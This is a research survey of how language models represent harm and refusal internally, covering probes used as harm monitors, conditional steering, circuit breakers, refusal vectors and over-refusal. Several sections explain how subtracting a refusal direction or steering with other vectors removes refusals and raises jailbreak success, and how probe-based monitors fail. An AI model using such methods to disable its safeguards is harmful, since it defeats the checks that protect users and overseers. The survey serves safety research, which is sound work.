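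Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two concepts at different places in the prompt. A chat model's input has a few fixed tokens after the user's last word that mark where the reply should begin. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last fixed token. They focused on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

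When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the final token they resembled those for other requests it had answered. When it refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and those for other refused requests at the final token. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

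Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They followed a request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. Refusals also tend to begin with "No", and adding the refusal direction produced "No" even when the request was for a bomb.

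Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison of positions on 15 models with a stricter test. They used prompts that one model refused and another answered, so a score that depends only on the prompt could not match both models' decisions. On their scale, such a score gets 0 and a model's own probability of opening with a refusal gets about 0.45. Readings at the end of the instruction scored 0.04, and readings at the final token scored 0.23. This supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues reported.

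One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but its end-of-instruction reading flagged the prompt as harmful, presumably because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and only its final-token reading flagged the prompt as harmful.

The token positions make the earlier disagreement harder to explain. Zou and colleagues by default read the final token, where the refusal signal should dominate, yet their harmfulness reading persisted under jailbreaks that stopped the refusals. Ball and colleagues found that the reading fell under jailbreaks, even though they took it at the end of the instruction, where the harmfulness signal should dominate. Layer depth may explain part of the disagreement, since Mishra and colleagues found that final-token readings begin to follow the model's decision only about 40 to 50% of the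 way through the layers.

*HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers in five model families. It also found that some classes of jailbreak suppressed the harmfulness direction and others the refusal direction. If so, Zou's group and Ball's group could each have been right about the jailbreaks they tested.

Papers also disagree about how well models register harm in different languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that in many languages, models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly at the layer that yields the refusal direction. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models do represent harm in less common languages but fail to act on it.

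### How useful is the signal as a monitor?

If a model registers harm even when it complies, developers could use that internal signal to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from activations at the end of the instruction. It correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe prompts. The harmfulness signal also barely changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

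Mishra and colleagues found that Latent Guard performed much worse on 2,248 requests reworded to look more or less harmful than they were. They set each detector to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At that setting, the median model's refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts and Latent Guard caught 23%, about the same as a classifier that uses only the words in the prompt. Llama Guard 3 outperformed Latent Guard on every model. Taking Latent Guard's reading at the final token raised its detection rate to 44%, but the reading there mostly predicts whether the model will refuse, so it tends to miss the same harmful prompts as the model.

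The comparison probably favors the harmfulness reading, because Mishra and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which missed many that were worded differently. The result also depends on which prompts are included. When persuasive framing disguised the request, the models refused only 5% of harmful prompts. Most activation readings detected more, and the best one taken at the end of the instruction detected 26%.

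In one comparison, Mishra and colleagues matched the probes' false alarm rate to the models' only on harmless requests that sounded alarming. Probes trained on more examples, 2,000 of each kind, caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models refused. But at the same threshold, a linear probe at the end of the instruction also flagged 59% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text, while the models refused only 4% of them. Models therefore carry a signal about harm that is partly separate from refusal, but much of it seems to follow the wording of the request, and it isn't reliably more robust than refusal.

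### Conditional steering

The piece-wise rule uses one vector both to detect harm and to respond to it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, split these jobs between two vectors. A condition vector detects a kind of prompt, and a separate refusal vector makes the model decline. The rule is

h′ = h + f·αv

where h is the activation, v is the refusal vector and α is its multiplier. The switch f is 1 if the similarity between the activation and the condition vector falls on the chosen side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Once the switch turns on, the steering continues for the rest of the answer.

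To build the condition vector, they contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories with ordinary instructions and took the first principal component. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. Adding the refusal vector without the switch made models refuse even a request to name two countries that use the euro. With the switch, Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Qwen 1.5's rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones.

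The harmless test prompts were everyday instructions, though, which are easy to tell from harmful ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with harmful requests that models had actually answered and harmless requests written to share their structure or alarming words. Across four steering methods, including the conditional one, general knowledge scores could stay nearly unchanged while the models wrongly refused many of these harmless requests. A switch that responds to wording would produce this pattern.

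*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that conditional steering often failed to trigger when used to reduce toxic text, especially in a small Gemma 2 model. Conditional steering also harmed knowledge and fluency in a small Qwen 2.5 model, though a larger Qwen 2.5 model kept its knowledge scores.

### Circuit breakers

Steering has to run alongside the model, and anyone who controls the software can switch it off. In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, which build the defence into the model through further training. *JPU* (2026) describes the method as rerouting the internal activations associated with harmful output while preserving the model's usefulness on benign tasks. Circuit breakers develop the 2023 idea of training a model towards chosen activations, and they don't depend on the model refusing.

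*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (August 2026) tested models with deliberately locked capabilities. Circuit breaking withstood fine-tuning and every fixed intervention the paper tested, but it left the locked capability intact. The paper also notes that stronger attacks do break circuit breakers.

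## How well did contrastive activation addition steer refusal?

The vector that Zou and colleagues used may have mixed harm with refusal. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues compared two answers to the same harmful question. Because both texts in a pair contain that question, subtracting the activations for one from those for the other should cancel most of the representation of harm and leave the difference between refusing and complying. The method averages this difference over hundreds of pairs.

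### Averaging over many questions

Each pair comes from a multiple-choice question with two options. In one refusal question, a user asks how to plagiarize an essay without detection. Option A suggests rewording sentences, and option B declines. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the question followed by the letter of the refusing option, and record the residual stream at that letter.
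2. Do the same with the letter of the complying option, and subtract this activation from the first.
3. Average the differences over all the questions.
4. When the model answers a new prompt, multiply the average by the chosen multiplier and add it at every token position after the prompt.

The steering vector at a given layer is therefore

v = (1/N) Σ (h₊ − h₋)

where N is the number of questions and h₊ and h₋ are the activations at the refusing and complying letters. Researchers call this the difference in means, because it equals the average of all the h₊ minus the average of all the h₋.

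A single letter can be a useful place to look for refusal because, by the time the model processes "B", attention has brought in information from the text of option B. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue writing after the letter, it usually justified that answer.

Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair. It is needed because the activations for "A" and "B" always differ, whatever the two options are. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first entry represents refusal and the second represents the letter. Their average is (3, 0), so the letter cancels. A difference that is the same in every pair remains, so if the refusing options tend to begin with "I cannot", the vector will partly represent that wording.

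### The refusal data

Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4 to write questions that a chat model should not answer directly. They built the refusal vector from 408 of these and tested it on another 50. At least one of the questions, a test prompt about the model's favourite planet, is not about harm.

Projecting the activations for the refusal questions onto their first two principal components showed where in the network refusal appears. The refusing and complying answers did not form separate clusters at layer 9 of Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, but did at layer 10. Steering worked best a little later, around layer 13 in the 7B model and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

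The vector seems to represent refusal more than harm. In one of the model's refusals, the words "I cannot help" had a positive component along the vector, while "hack into your friend's Instagram account" had a negative one. If the vector represented harm, the second phrase would probably have had a positive component.

### Strong results on multiple choice, weak results in free text

The table compares refusal with corrigibility, meaning a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability the model gave to the option showing the behaviour. GPT-4 rated each free-text answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

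| Test | Behaviour | Multiplier −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 7B | Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Multiple choice, 13B | Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Free text, 7B | Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Multiple choice, 7B | Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Multiple choice, 13B | Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Free text, 7B | Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |

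The refusal vector clearly steered multiple-choice answers in both directions but did almost nothing in free text. Subtracting and adding it gave average free-text scores 0.02 apart, or one point in total across all 50 answers. The corrigibility score doubled over the same range of multipliers, so the method can carry over from multiple choice to free text, but it didn't for refusal at these multipliers.

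This conflicts with the paper's general claim that steering raised and lowered the GPT-4 ratings for all seven behaviours it tested. Larger multipliers may have had more effect. When asked about its favourite planet, Llama 2 7B Chat said that it had no personal preferences when the multiplier was 2, and chose Earth when it was −2. But one example doesn't show how often this happens, and Panickssery and colleagues kept the multipliers small because larger ones made the text worse.

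The test may be partly at fault. Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on the same multiple-choice questions. Training it to choose the complying option reduced the probability of the refusing option from 0.74 to 0.00, but lowered the free-text score only from 4.62 to 4.34. Training it to refuse raised the probability to 1.00 and the free-text score to 5.34. Since fine-tuning completely determined the multiple-choice answers but had only a modest effect on free text, either choosing a letter has little to do with refusing in practice, or the ratings were not sensitive enough to pick up the change.

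After the model was fine-tuned to refuse, adding the refusal vector lowered its free-text score from 5.34 to 4.42. Panickssery and colleagues called such interactions between steering and fine-tuning counter-intuitive and did not explain this one.

### Steering against a system prompt

A system prompt is the instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13B model with a system prompt telling it to always refuse and with another telling it to never refuse. The table gives the probability of the refusing option.

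| System prompt | Multiplier −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Always refuse | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Never refuse | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The prompt increased refusal more than the vector did, raising the probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the vector. Using both worked slightly worse than the prompt alone. The vector was much better at decreasing refusal. Subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56, while telling the model never to refuse lowered it only to 0.74. This would be expected if safety training teaches a model to ignore instructions not to refuse but doesn't protect the activations behind refusal. The comparison used only one pair of system prompts and multiple-choice questions, and a better prompt might have had more effect.

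### Effects on general knowledge

To check for side effects, Panickssery and colleagues used 570 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They reduced each question to two options and recorded the probability that the 13B model gave to the correct one. This probability averaged 0.63 without steering, 0.64 with the refusal vector subtracted and 0.59 with it added. They concluded that steering does not significantly affect performance. But guessing would give 0.50, so adding the refusal vector removed almost a third of the model's 0.13 margin over chance. Refusal was the only one of the seven behaviours for which adding the vector lowered the average by more than 0.01.

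### Vectors from the base model

Panickssery and colleagues also built vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model, which has had no chat or safety training, and added them to the chat model. The vectors still steered it, especially between layers 10 and 15. Vectors from the two models were unusually similar in roughly the same layers.

This suggests that safety training builds on a contrast between refusing and complying that the base model already represents. The base model's training text contains many examples of people declining requests, so it could have learned the contrast from them. Safety training might then mainly teach the model when to use that representation. The transfer fits this account but doesn't prove it, because it shows only that the base model distinguishes written refusals from written answers, not that it has anything like a policy of refusing.

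### Does the effect hold up in other models?

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models, using the multiple-choice refusal questions. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers at every size, but its effect shrank as the models grew. On their fitted curve, the peak effect falls from about 0.21 at 7B to 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. The curve has three adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so it is a poor guide to other sizes. Larger models may just need a larger multiplier, a possibility Ali and colleagues left for later work.

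They also found that subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it at all three sizes. They attribute this to safety training having already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, which leaves more room to go down than up. The original figures fit this explanation. The 7B model starts at 0.74, so its probability of refusing can rise by at most 0.26 but can fall by up to 0.74.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) repeated the tests on Llama 2 7B Chat and three newer models of similar size. The multiple-choice results held up well. Across the seven behaviours, steering changed the probabilities by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. For refusal in Llama 2, layer 13 again worked best.

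The free-text results were again weak. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered. Averaged over the four models, refusal scored 2.62 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered this modestly to 2.25, but adding it did not increase refusal, which scored 2.51. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, moved as intended, from 1.35 with its vector subtracted to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and had to drop 7 of the refusal prompts for Llama 3.1 because its answers never ended when the vector was subtracted. Raj had chosen the multipliers to protect scores on three tests of knowledge and common sense, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which was not among them, fell by about 10 percentage points on average across the behaviours.

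### When are steering vectors reliable?

An average effect can hide large differences between inputs. Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that, for some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 behaviours that did not include refusal.

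The best predictors of reliable steering were geometric. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. In the earlier example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with their average, (3, 0). The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which points in the same direction, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with that average, so a vector built from them represents neither well. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along the vector.

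From layer 10 onwards, refusal separates cleanly, so we would expect steering to work well on multiple-choice questions, as Panickssery and colleagues found. The separation doesn't help predict how well steering works on free text, because Braun also measured success with two-option questions.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) raised a different objection in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*: contrastive activation addition adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal component is above 5, and a harmless prompt has a component of 1 and a harmful one has 6. Adding 2 gives 3 and 8, so the model still answers the first and refuses the second. Adding 5 makes it refuse both, but pushes the harmful prompt to 11, which may be far outside the range that later layers normally receive. The multiplier alone therefore does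 not determine what the model will do. In Llama 3 8B, the same multiplier gave different refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. Overshooting might also explain why the vector became counterproductive in models that a system prompt or fine-tuning had already pushed towards refusal, though nobody has tested this.

### Side effects on safety and over-refusal

A vector for refusal can increase refusals in free text when the prompts are plainly harmful. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) built one from harmful prompts with refusing and complying answers. Adding it reduced compliance with 320 harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 25.3% to 15.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The effect is much clearer than in the original free-text scores, perhaps because these prompts leave less doubt about what counts as refusing.

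Steering also reduced the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the models answered in full, from 56.3% to 38.4% for Qwen and from 43.7% to 39.0% for Llama. Aravindan and colleagues then adjusted the vector by gradient descent to keep the steered behavior on harmful prompts and restore the unsteered behavior on harmless ones. Qwen's full answers to harmless requests recovered to 61.3%, but its compliance with harmful ones rose back to 27.5%, which erased most of the safety gain.

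Vectors for other behaviours can change refusal by accident. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on six models. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The angle between a trait's vector and the model's refusal direction predicted this effect better than the trait's meaning did. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when the vector pointed partly against the refusal direction and less often when it pointed partly along it. In five of the six models, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one type of attack. The relationship was steeper in the larger Qwen models, so the weaker steering that Ali and colleagues saw in large Llama models does not mean that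 large models are safe from these side effects.

Li and colleagues then removed the overlap from each vector before adding it. In the five larger models, this shrank the effect on jailbreaks by only about 15 to 25%. The overlap therefore causes some of the damage, but most of it must come from something else, such as other directions that also affect refusal.

Developers might also want to steer the other way, to stop a model refusing harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five methods for this, including a difference in means, on four models. They built the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests. With the difference in means, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92% of harmless but alarming requests, up from 84%, and its safety score on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. When the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, steering lowered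 the score from 0.55 to 0.27.

The other methods and models showed the same pattern to varying degrees. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks move the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones, which agrees with Ball and colleagues' findings. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will therefore do the same for disguised harmful ones. Such a vector would appear safe if tested only on plain harmful requests.

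### Is one direction enough?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi, Panickssery and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depends on a single direction. Later work has mostly confirmed that one direction can control refusal but has challenged the idea that there is only one.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons. Some prompts were harmful, some lacked necessary information, and some asked for things that a language model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same result. As the multiplier rose, the model refused more of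 the prompts it should refuse and more of the harmless ones, at similar rates. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, with one producing statements about policy and another requests for more detail.

These findings are compatible if the directions share a common part. For example, the directions (0.7, 0.7, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.7) have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the first entry controls whether the model refuses and the other two control how, then adding 10 times either direction to an activation raises the first entry by 7, so both cause refusal, but in different styles. Joad and colleagues found some support for this when they used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into smaller features. Many features were common to several kinds of refusal, and others were specific to one.

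However, suppressing the direction for safety refusals largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, but they still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction may therefore explain refusals of harmful requests but leave out much of what makes a model decline.

Even for harmful requests, more than one direction may control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in different languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions in 2025, each direction able to control refusal. A cone is a set of directions that fan out from a point, and any mixture of two of them is also in the set. This would help explain why removing one direction from Li and colleagues' vectors left most of their effect on jailbreaks intact.

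Over-refusal appears to be spread across even more directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variation in a model's activations when it refuses. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more components than refusals of harmful ones. An intervention on one or a few directions might therefore miss much of what causes over-refusal, even if it controls refusals of harmful requests well.
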